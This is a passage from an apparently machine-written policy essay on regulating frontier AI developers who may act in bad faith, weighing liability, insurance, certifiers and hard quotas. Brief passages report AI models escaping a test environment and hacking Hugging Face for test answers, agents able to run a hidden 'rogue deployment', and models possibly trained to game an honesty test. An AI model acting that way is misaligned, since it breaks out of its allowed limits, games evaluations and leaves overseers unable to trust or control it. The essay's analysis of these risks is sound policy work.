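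Even then, the company blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels unless it gave an explanation.

Two features of this case help in judging AI companies. An honest carmaker has no reason to write software that cleans the exhaust only during a test, so the code proved intent once investigators understood it. The engineers could find the discrepancy because anyone can get hold of a car and drive it, whereas nobody outside an AI company can get hold of its internal model and test it.

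### Weakened and missed commitments

The cases below are all less clear than that of Volkswagen's software. Most concern voluntary promises by companies, and the evidence often fits more than one motive.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish policies for handling severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in December 2025. A missing policy is easy to notice, so it suggests indifference or a lack of staff more than deceit.

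Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause development if a model became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and turned some of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not necessarily follow alone. The safety index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pause commitments.

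Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Governments had acted slowly, and the company could not meet some of the higher standards by itself. Tests were also less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and accept that the competitive problem is real. They add that a footnote in the old pledge allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not match Anthropic's. Many readers thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment.

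Commercial pressure is the best explanation of this retreat. A firm acting in bad faith would more likely have kept the pledge and quietly misjudged its own models, whereas Anthropic announced the change and drew heavy criticism. But the dates of its internal test results matter. Dropping the pledge was a change of plan if every model was still well below the threshold, but it would look more like an escape if the company had already seen a model cross it. Anthropic says it acted before reaching the higher levels, but outsiders cannot check this.

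Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and led its revision, gave unusually direct evidence of a motive to misreport. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to the pressure. Still, a company that sets its own costly limit and judges whether it has reached it has a reason to misreport, even if it adopted the limit sincerely.

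Gallagher describes three other cases, drawing on the Midas Project, a watchdog group. One concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and under the company's published framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

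On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. This is evidence against concealment, but a company can be open about how it reads the rules and still comply in form only. Internal messages could show whether OpenAI's staff had always read the framework that way or adopted the reading when the model was ready to release.

Google may have misstated which model one of its products used. Also in February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 model, so the earlier evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests.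 A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

If the inference is right, the first answer was false, though a press officer might have repeated it in good faith and the further tests might have been thorough. Google's records would show which model was running and when the tests took place, so an official with access to them could probably find out in an afternoon whether the answer was false.

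xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent.

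An exception made within a week is hard to explain as an error, and of the cases here it looks the most like compliance in form. The 49 per cent might be a coincidence, real progress that stopped just inside the limit, or the result of training the model specifically for MASK. New questions of the same kind would help distinguish these explanations, because a model trained only to pass MASK should do noticeably worse on them.

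### Safety work and lobbying as ways to avoid rules

Technical safety work can both protect the public and keep regulators away. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. Some techniques help a company avoid existing law. For example, a messaging service that encrypts messages so that it cannot read them also cannot give their contents to investigators. Other techniques help a company influence future law. A company can present its own tests and standards as the serious approach to safety, and so steer legislators towards voluntary rules that the industry controls.

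Yew and Judge's examples include Anthropic's 2024 response to a Californian safety bill, in which the company gave the immaturity of AI testing as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. In comments on a draft of the European AI Act, Google argued that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to provide the direct access to datasets that the draft required. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people.

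A company's argument that AI tests are too crude to support a law can be true even if it is convenient for the company. AI testing was immature in 2024, and Anthropic's trouble with biological tests suggests that it still was in 2026. The argument would be in bad faith if the company's scientists privately trusted the tests, but only internal documents could show that. It would also be suspicious if a company made this argument and then relied on the same tests to declare a model safe.

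The safety index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy" despite its chief executive's public concern about safety. Opposing a bill is lawful, and a company can sincerely think a bill is badly drafted. But lobbying does show that these companies have a financial interest in the rules and act on it, so legislators should be careful about accepting the companies' advice on how much oversight the companies need.

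### Candour that costs something

Companies have also disclosed damaging facts and given up revenue. These actions are stronger evidence of good faith when a dishonest firm would have found them too expensive or could easily have kept quiet.

The best example is an outside assessment in early 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run without human knowledge. That finding is unflattering to the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the assessment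 was a pilot covering one month, the companies chose to join, and xAI did not take part.

Disclosures of incidents are more mixed evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a test. Anthropic later reported that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both reports were embarrassing, but the victims might have discovered the break-ins anyway, and a firm acting in bad faith would also want to publish its own account first.

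A less dramatic disclosure by OpenAI is better evidence of good faith. In May 2026 the company reported that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models during training. Researchers warn against this practice because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI found no clear evidence of damage. Outsiders could hardly have detected the mistake, so the company could have said nothing at little risk.

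NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The American government did not restrict the model until two months later, so the company probably accepted a real loss of sales. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June is weaker evidence of restraint. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government had requested the limit, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

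In November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic told Axios it had postponed the main training of a recent model to strengthen security. Either delay could have been costly in such a competitive market. But software often ships late for ordinary reasons, and citing safety makes a developer look better. Project records from before each delay would show whether the safety team had asked for it.

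### A probability of bad faith, or only a possibility?

Evidence of bad faith has to be something dishonest firms do more often than honest ones. Weakened promises are poor evidence by this standard. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is acting in bad faith. If 80 per cent of dishonest firms and 60 per cent of honest ones would abandon a costly pledge that their rivals had not made, then learning that the company has abandoned its pledge should raise her estimate only to about 36 per cent. Finding software designed to cheat tests, like Volkswagen's, would make her nearly certain, because honest firms almost never write it.

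These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only what companies published, watchdogs noticed or employees leaked, and omit any concealment that succeeded. Honesty also varies between companies, so one that opens its internal models to critics deserves a different estimate from one that exempts a product from a limit it set a week earlier. A company's behaviour may also change when its money runs short or a rival moves ahead.

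The record suggests that bad faith among frontier developers is more than a bare possibility. Developers have a strong motive to hide things, which one company's own policy designer has described, and ample opportunity, particularly with internal models. A few of their acts also look like compliance in form only. None of these cases shows a frontier developer lying to a regulator as Volkswagen did, and some developers have disclosed information against their own interests, which makes it implausible that every firm conceals whatever it can. This evidence is enough to justify testing any oversight regime against bad-faith firms, but not to put a percentage on how likely such firms are.

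A legislature that compares average payoffs needs to know how often firms act in bad faith, and that percentage is missing. With the invented payoffs used earlier and a regulator that fails half the time, minimal oversight has the best average if firms act in bad faith less than about 56 per cent of the time. Conservative oversight is best between 56 and 67 per cent, and activist oversight above that. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is not enough to tell which of these ranges the industry falls in, which is a reason to consider maximin or minimax regret instead of averages.

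## How well does minimal oversight hold up if firms exploit it?

A legislature that cannot tell how often developers act in bad faith might still choose minimal oversight, because officials need little information to run it. Officials have no licences to grant or refuse, so companies gain little by winning them over. Developers can keep trying different safety methods, and courts and customers punish mistakes after they happen.

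Dean Ball, the policy researcher who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a new agency would get the tools it needed. The American office that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support, yet in 2025 it was still underfunded and using outdated computers.

Markets correct some failures without help from officials. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of models that invent facts. Their unreliability slows sales to banks and other cautious buyers, so a developer that fixes the problem can expect to win business. Competition does much less to protect third parties from a rare catastrophe.

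### Would stronger rules work anyway?

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that verification problems limit what any regulation of frontier development can achieve. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. From the outside, training an AI model looks like any other heavy computing, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds.

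Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements only while they give up little by complying, and that restraint on AI would mean giving up military advantages. Too many people, including patients and farmers, stand to gain from AI for governments to hold it back for long. Koonin doubts that safety tests before release would help much, given the range of risks and the speed of change, and is sceptical of supervising AI companies like banks. Bank supervisors have leverage because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or release its model to everyone.

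This is a strong argument against promising to control AI worldwide, but a weaker one against overseeing a few known companies in one country. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, which is a far smaller project than a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, observes that frontier models depend on chips that are very hard to make and much easier for governments to see than software. Moving abroad would also be costly for a company with its data centres, staff and main customers in the United States.

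Koonin accepts much of this. The paper recommends requiring American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them and demand fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. This goes well beyond minimal oversight, although Koonin warns that such duties can turn into "compliance theater". The verification problem also weakens minimal oversight, since a firm acting in bad faith has little to fear from having to publish statements that nobody can check.

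### How liability deters, and when it stops deterring

Suppose a firm spends x a year on safety, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p(x), and the catastrophe would do harm H. A firm that has to pay for all the harm will choose x to minimise x + p(x)H. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so the firm spends the right amount on safety without any official telling it how much to spend.

If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than H, it can lose only A, so it will minimise x + p(x)A instead. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In the invented example below, a catastrophe would do $50 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $150 million a year would cut its yearly probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society.

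| The firm's position | Most it can expect to pay after a catastrophe | Yearly saving from the measure | Does it pay $150 million for the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full, and victims can prove the cause | $50 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| It has only $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | No |
| It can pay in full, but victims have a 25 per cent chance of proving the cause | $12.5 billion on average | $125 million | No |

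A small effect works in the opposite direction. If the poorer firm buys the measure and a catastrophe happens anyway, it has $150 million less to lose to its victims. Trout notes, following Shavell, that this matters little when accidents are rare. In the example, it lowers the measure's effective cost by about $1.5 million, far too little to change the decision. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care.

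The last row of the table matters most for bad faith, because a firm can itself reduce the chance that victims prove the cause. A rich firm that skips the measure faces expected damages of $1 billion a year if victims can always prove the cause. If deleting records and avoiding awkward tests reduces that chance to 25 per cent, the firm saves $750 million, five times the cost of the measure, and the measure is then no longer worth buying. Liability therefore gives firms a reason to hide evidence as well as to take care, and hiding evidence may cost them much less.

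Courts can offset this by awarding more than the harm done. With a 25 per cent chance of proof, damages would have to be four times the harm, or $200 billion, and few firms could pay that much. Proof is also likely to be difficult. A person infected by an artificial virus will not know that a model was used to make it, let alone which one, and the developer holds most of the records. Ball points out that courts dismiss most such cases or the parties settle them, so few end in a public finding of fact. Only about half the money that American defendants pay reaches the victims.

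Damages also cannot undo irreversible harm, such as deaths. The threat of paying them can still deter firms beforehand, but only if managers take it seriously. Many managers will have changed jobs before a rare disaster happens, and a founder who is sure it never will has no reason to spend money preventing it.

### Can developers pay?

Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily, with net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because both were losing money but might have raised more, unless the disaster frightened investors away. The figures date from mid-2025, and startup finances change quickly.

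Trout concludes that an inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. That follows for a loss of $20 billion, but the figure is based on the limits of insurance, not on how much damage a disaster could do. An epidemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, which even Alphabet could not pay.

Trout also argues that liability could fail to deter even a company that can pay all the damages it owes. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Both men have described the race to build more advanced AI as a contest over humanity's future. A startup's managers may also fear falling behind a rival this year much more than a lawsuit that may never come.

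### What insurers can and cannot correct

Insurance can restore some of the missing incentive by replacing a possible future loss with a yearly premium. Suppose the law requires the firm with $5 billion to carry a $20 billion policy. Its insurer expects to pay $400 million a year in claims without the safety measure and $200 million with it. If the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the measure, it can lower the premium by up to $200 million, which is more than the measure costs.

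Trout gives examples of insurers doing this kind of work. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the American road safety agency did. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer. Insurers make the most effort when, as in frontier AI, they have a few large clients and a single loss would be so big that they cannot wait to learn from accidents.

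However, an insurer pays for its client's legal liability, which can be much smaller than the harm, so it can save money either by preventing accidents or by helping the client avoid blame. Trout cites research in which insurers coached employers mainly on avoiding discrimination suits, and in which lawyers hired by insurers after cyberattacks hid damaging information. An insurer might similarly help a developer hide a test result. Trout suggests making developers liable whether or not they were at fault, so that they gain less from legal manoeuvres.

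A developer that deceives its insurer also undermines the insurance. The insurer can base the premium only on what it sees, and a firm that shows officials a tamer version of its model can show the insurer the same version. Insurers do not cover deliberate wrongdoing and may refuse to pay if the client broke the policy's terms. Victims could then get nothing from the insurer, and the developer could be bankrupt.

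In 2025 there was little catastrophe insurance for AI. Existing policies almost always excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures, and they capped each claim. Firms are unlikely to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, because an overconfident founder sees no need for it and a firm without the assets to pay damages would be buying protection for other people.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, therefore proposes a legal duty to insure only against catastrophes. The duty should encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers, and stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Members of a mutual would share one another's losses, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected, and their engineers would know where to look. But they would also share an interest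 in keeping bad news from the public. A state that forces developers to buy this cover before anyone is hurt has moved from minimal towards conservative oversight.

### Private certifiers in place of lawsuits

Ball would replace part of this liability with private inspection. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet its standards and submit to an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law (the law of civil wrongs) for harm that users caused by misusing its models.

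Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and an AI firm that had to pay for every misuse of intelligence would be liable for most of what people do. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business had used Manus and harmed somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however small its part in the harm.

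The protection would not cover developers' own use of a model, so they would remain liable if, for instance, it escaped from a test and defrauded people. They would also lose the protection if they acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every developer that used that certifier.

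Under this arrangement, an outsider examines the firm before anyone is hurt, which is a clear advantage over waiting for a lawsuit. But the protection covers user misuse, so it would apply to the virus made with a model's help, one of the worst harms people fear from frontier AI. The exception for deceit would apply if the developer had hidden its test result, but victims would have to prove the deceit, with the evidence in the developer's files. A developer that met a weak standard in form only might keep its protection entirely.

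Another weakness is that the certifier audits companies only once a year, while Ball notes that they update their models almost every week. The commission would probably discover a lax certifier only after a disaster. If most leading developers had chosen that certifier, cancelling its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well hesitate to do it. Because joining is voluntary, a firm can also choose whichever system it finds easier to fool.

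Ball allows for a version that would meet some of these objections. Full protection could apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that level, developers could face ordinary liability, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise. Ordinary liability would keep the threat of damages for the largest harms, although the developer might be unable to pay them.

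### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Legislators who want minimal oversight often propose regulating the uses of AI rather than its development. Ball objects that if an AI agent committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one while the developer had little duty to prevent the next. A weak safety rule for the businesses that adapt AI can also leave the final product less safe than no rule at all, according to a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

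Their model has a general developer, which builds the technology, and a specialist, which adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. Events follow a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms.
2. The two firms bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The general developer brings the technology to safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀².
4. The specialist raises it to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)², or drops out.
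5. The firms share revenue of r × b₁, so a safer product earns more.

If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each firm contributes 0.25 without regulation. The final safety level is then 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's current safety level of 0.50. The general developer moves first and knows that the law will force the specialist to make up any shortfall, so it contributes nothing. The specialist has to supply all 0.49, which leaves it a profit of about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

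That fall is tiny, but a weaker rule can lower safety further. With the same figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the product's safety to that minimum, so a requirement of 0.38 lowers it to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the general developer earns more by carrying on as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule will backfire whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. Such a rule applies only to the specialist and is weaker than the safety level the firms would have reached without it. A stricter rule cannot backfire in this way. Minimum levels for both firms can benefit everyone. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to agree to these levels without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep its word.

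In this model, the general developer exploits the rule openly, out of ordinary self-interest, and the specialist always complies. If the specialist secretly ignored the rule after the general developer had cut its effort to zero, the specialist would contribute only its usual 0.25, and the product would be half as safe as before the regulator acted.

The model assumes that safer products earn more. That is reasonable for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but customers will pay much less for a safeguard that stops strangers from making a virus. A general developer that spends almost nothing on such a safeguard has little effort to cut in response to a weak rule, so the rule can hardly make matters worse. The model's result is a good reason not to put all the duties on specialists, but it does not justify leaving the general developer unregulated.

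### Is doing nothing the safest choice?

Policymakers who know little about the effects of their actions may get the best guaranteed result by doing nothing. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) proves this for a broad class of economic policy problems, such as setting interest rates to influence both inflation and unemployment.

Suppose a policymaker wants to raise two outcomes by 1 each. An action of strength a raises them by θ₁a and θ₂a, and the loss is the sum of the squared misses, (1 − θ₁a)² + (1 − θ₂a)². Doing nothing gives a loss of exactly 2. The policymaker has only noisy estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ and cannot rule out that the action helps one outcome as much as it hurts the other. If θ₂ = −θ₁, the loss is 2 + 2θ₁²a², so any action increases the loss. A policymaker who wants the smallest worst-case expected loss should therefore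 do nothing, whatever the estimates are. With at least two outcomes and two policy instruments, doing nothing is also the only choice under minimax regret.

Frontier regulation could easily have such conflicting effects, for example if stricter oversight prevented accidents but delayed useful products. Bad faith seems to strengthen the argument for inaction. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, even with only one outcome to influence, inaction is the only minimax choice under both rules if the evidence may be biased as well as noisy, even very slightly. Noise alone does not have this effect. A regulator that relies on developers' own reports has to expect some bias.

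The proofs depend on inaction causing a known, fixed loss, which is always 2 in the example. This condition does not hold for frontier AI, because the loss from leaving developers alone depends on how dangerous their models are and how honestly the firms behave, and a regulator knows neither. In the invented payoffs used earlier, minimal oversight yields −40 when firms act in bad faith, and −500 if an untested model helps somebody to start an epidemic. When inaction can also lead to a terrible outcome, it no longer guarantees the best result.

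The theorem can allow for uncertainty about how far outcomes are from their targets, provided that uncertainty is unrelated to errors in the evidence about what the policy does. That condition is doubtful here because developers supply much of the evidence on both, and those with the most dangerous models may have the strongest reason to slant it.

"Doing nothing" means keeping the present policy, which would be minimal oversight in a country with no AI law. In a country that already licensed frontier models, the same mathematics would favour keeping the licences. The result is an argument against changing policy on poor evidence, and a supporter of activist oversight could use it too.

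Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer a cautious rule to inaction. Under this rule, a policymaker acts less forcefully when the evidence is weak. With one outcome and a target of 1, a policymaker who took the estimated effect X at face value would choose an action of 1/X. The cautious action is X/(X² + σ²), where σ is the standard error of the estimate. If X is 1, the policymaker acts at half strength when σ is 1 and at 99 per cent of full strength when σ is 0.1. With a single policy instrument and unbiased evidence, the worst-case expected loss from this rule is only about 10 per cent higher than from doing nothing, and the rule does far better when the evidence is good.

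Bias undermines the cautious rule much more than noise does, because it can make a useless policy look effective. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prefer rough but unbiased estimates to precise ones that may be biased. A frontier AI regulator following this advice would favour a few crude tests by an independent laboratory over many detailed results that the developer has chosen to share.

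## Why might fixed limits give the best guarantee?

A regulator who fixes a limit in advance can apply it without the developer's own safety results, so the developer gains little by slanting them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) made this idea precise in *Robust Technology Regulation*. They looked for the rule that guarantees society the best result when the regulator does not know what a firm will learn about its technology or how much risk it will accept. In their November 2025 revision, that rule is a hard quota, which lets the firm develop the technology freely up to a ceiling and no further.

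### A firm that learns in private

The technology in their model is either safe or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm develops it in steps, which could stand for larger training runs or wider release. Each step makes a safe technology more valuable and a harmful one more damaging, and nobody can undo a step.

The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be safe. Both may learn more as development goes on, but the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. For any given belief about safety, the firm also wants to take development at least as far as society would. This may be because other people bear part of the harm, because the firm keeps an unusually large share of the gains, or because it is racing its rivals.

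Suppose each step is worth 10 to society if the technology is safe and −100 if it is harmful. The firm gets the full 10 but bears only 20 of the 100 in losses. If p is the probability that the technology is safe, the expected value of a step is 10p − 20(1 − p) for the firm and 10p − 100(1 − p) for society. The firm therefore wants to continue whenever p is above 0.667, but continuing benefits society on average only when p is above 0.909. If p is 0.8, each step has an expected gain of 4 for the firm and an expected loss of 12 for society. Over ten steps at that probability, society's expected loss is 120, and a limit of two steps would reduce it to 24.

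A ban would reduce it to zero, so with these figures no sensible regulator would choose a limit of two. A limit above zero makes sense when early steps are less dangerous than later ones. In a second version of the example, the first step of a harmful technology causes 15 units of harm to society, the second 30, the third 45 and so on. The firm still bears a fifth of the harm, and the probability of safety is still 0.8.

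| Step | Society's expected gain | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | −1 | 6.2 |
| 10 | −22 | 2.0 |
| 13 | −31 | 0.2 |
| 14 | −34 | −0.4 |

Society would stop after two steps, with an expected gain of 7. Left alone, the firm would take 13 steps, and society would expect to lose 169.

### What the regulator tries to guarantee

The regulator first publishes a schedule of charges, φ. A firm that stops after n steps pays φ(n), which may be a tax, a subsidy or an infinite charge (in effect, a ban). An imaginary opponent, whom economists call nature, then picks the firm's learning process, F, to do society the most harm. The firm might learn nothing, discover the truth at once or pick up hints along the way. It updates its belief as it goes and stops where its expected profit after charges is highest.

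Write n(φ, F) for that stopping point, μ for the firm's belief in safety when it gets there, and V for society's expected payoff. The regulator's problem is

sup_φ inf_F E[V(μ, n(φ, F))]

where sup and inf are, roughly, the maximum and the minimum. In words, she applies maximin to what the firm might learn, judging each schedule by the worst average result that any learning process could produce.

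The regulator still averages over the safe and harmful cases, using the starting probability of 0.8. If she prepared for the worst on this question too, she would assume the technology was harmful and forbid every step.

### Why a hard quota solves the problem

The regulator sets the quota in Theorem 1 at the point where she would stop if she controlled development herself and had only her own information. In the second example, that is after two steps. She charges nothing for steps up to that point and prohibits all later ones.

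No schedule can guarantee more than this, because the firm may learn nothing that the regulator does not know. The firm then has no private knowledge for a schedule to exploit, so the regulator can do no better than bring about the level she would have picked herself, which is worth 7 in the example.

The quota also yields at least 7 on average. If the firm reaches the limit, development ends where the regulator planned. If it stops early, it must have had news bad enough to discourage a firm bolder than society, and a more cautious regulator with the same news would have wanted to stop too. Anything the firm learns in private can therefore only help. For instance, if the technology is harmful, the firm might have a 50 per cent chance of finding out after the first step. It would then abandon the technology, which saves society a harm of 30 with a probability of 10 per cent and raises the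 expected result from 7 to 10.

This argument depends on leaving the firm's incentives unchanged below the limit. A charge of 7 per step would make the firm stop after one step even without bad news, and society would lose the expected benefit of 2 from the second step. A subsidy of 7 for the second step would make the firm take it even if it knew that the technology was harmful, because the firm bears only 6 of the harm from that step.

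The ban above the limit can block steps that society would want. If a firm hears no bad news after the first step, its belief rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, and at that belief society would want five steps. But the regulator cannot tell this firm from one with mixed evidence and a belief of 0.7, and both want to continue.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, also included a fixed fee for any development of the technology. A firm cannot recover the fee by stopping early, so the fee does not affect how far the firm goes. Koh and Sanguanmoo dropped it from their main result when they stopped counting tax revenue as a benefit. If the regulator does value revenue, the fee returns, but the limit changes too, because she gives weight to profits she can tax. In the second example, if a unit of revenue counts as much as a unit of society's other gains, the limit rises from two steps to four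 and the fee is 26. A treasury that depended on such fees would have a reason to want looser limits.

### Weak optimism

The ban mainly protects society against weak optimism, in which a firm becomes hopeful enough to continue but not hopeful enough for society to want it to. Even an honest firm can reach this point if its threshold for continuing is lower than society's and it sees mildly encouraging evidence.

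Such evidence can be worse than none. In the first set of figures, society loses 100 on every step of a harmful technology. If the starting probability of safety is 0.6, the firm expects to lose 2 on each step, so it does not begin. If it then has a safety test that passes every safe technology and catches 30 per cent of harmful ones, a pass raises the firm's belief that the technology is safe to 0.68, just above its threshold, and it takes ten steps. Averaged over passes and failures, society's expected loss is 220 with the test and zero without it.

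In Theorem 4, Koh and Sanguanmoo derive the learning process that is worst for society. It resembles this test spread over the whole course of development. At each step the firm hears either conclusive bad news or nothing, and bad news is just common enough that hearing nothing leaves the firm willing to take one more step. The firm always develops safe technologies in full, and it develops harmful ones as far as its incentives allow.

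Frontier AI could easily follow this pattern if its main harms are rare and extreme. A month without a catastrophe is only weak evidence of safety, because a catastrophe would be unlikely in any one month even if the models were dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. The company may well learn this way, but what it learns protects the public only if the company stops when society would want it to.

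### Why a tax can fail without bound

Economists often prefer to tax a harmful activity and let firms decide how much of it to do. In the first example, a tax of 7.27 per step would work perfectly, because it would raise the firm's threshold from 0.667 to 0.909, the same as society's. But to choose the right tax, the regulator has to know the firm's gains and losses. If the firm expected to earn 40 from each successful step because it hoped to win a monopoly, its threshold under the same tax would be only 0.45.

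The second example shows a deeper problem, which arises even when the regulator knows the firm's payoffs. A tax of 6.5 per step makes a firm that learns nothing stop after two steps, as society wants. If the firm then grows weakly optimistic, it continues. By step 100 it may be 98.9 per cent sure that the technology is safe, which is sure enough to pay the tax and take the step. Society would want it to be 99.3 per cent sure, because a harmful technology would do 1,500 units of damage at that step alone. As development goes on, the potential damage grows as fast as the remaining chance of harm shrinks.

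With 100 possible steps, the worst learning process gives society an expected loss of about 490. With 1,000, the loss is about 5,800, and it grows without bound as the number of possible steps increases. The quota guarantees a gain of 7 however many steps are possible.

Small differences in attitude to risk can produce this result. Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example in which consumption grows exponentially with each step if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. They measure caution with a standard coefficient, which is higher for those more reluctant to gamble. If society's coefficient is 2, its worst-case payoff without a limit levels off at about −3 when the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but falls without bound when the firm's is 1.4. The threshold is 1.5, and a tax proportional to the level of development does not change it.

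A tax that rises steeply enough with each step gives better protection, and a hard quota is the extreme case, in which the charge jumps from zero to infinity. If a legislature could not pass a quota for political reasons, it could still get part of the benefit from a sharply rising tax.

### How far the result extends

The quota's guarantee holds even if the regulator is also unsure what the firm wants or misjudges its appetite for risk, because she sets the limit from society's payoffs and her own information. It also holds if the firm decides how much to investigate and the regulator does not know what investigation costs. If the regulator learns nothing during development, the guarantee holds even when the firm is foolish in some ways, such as ignoring what it might find out later.

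Asking the firm to report its beliefs cannot raise the guarantee, because in the worst case the firm has no extra knowledge to report. Reports might still help in better cases.

Many other rules give the same guarantee, including some that pay the firm to reach the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the plain quota is never worse, and sometimes better, than the ones that do not switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding further development. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the quota halfway, although she may move the limit as she learns more.

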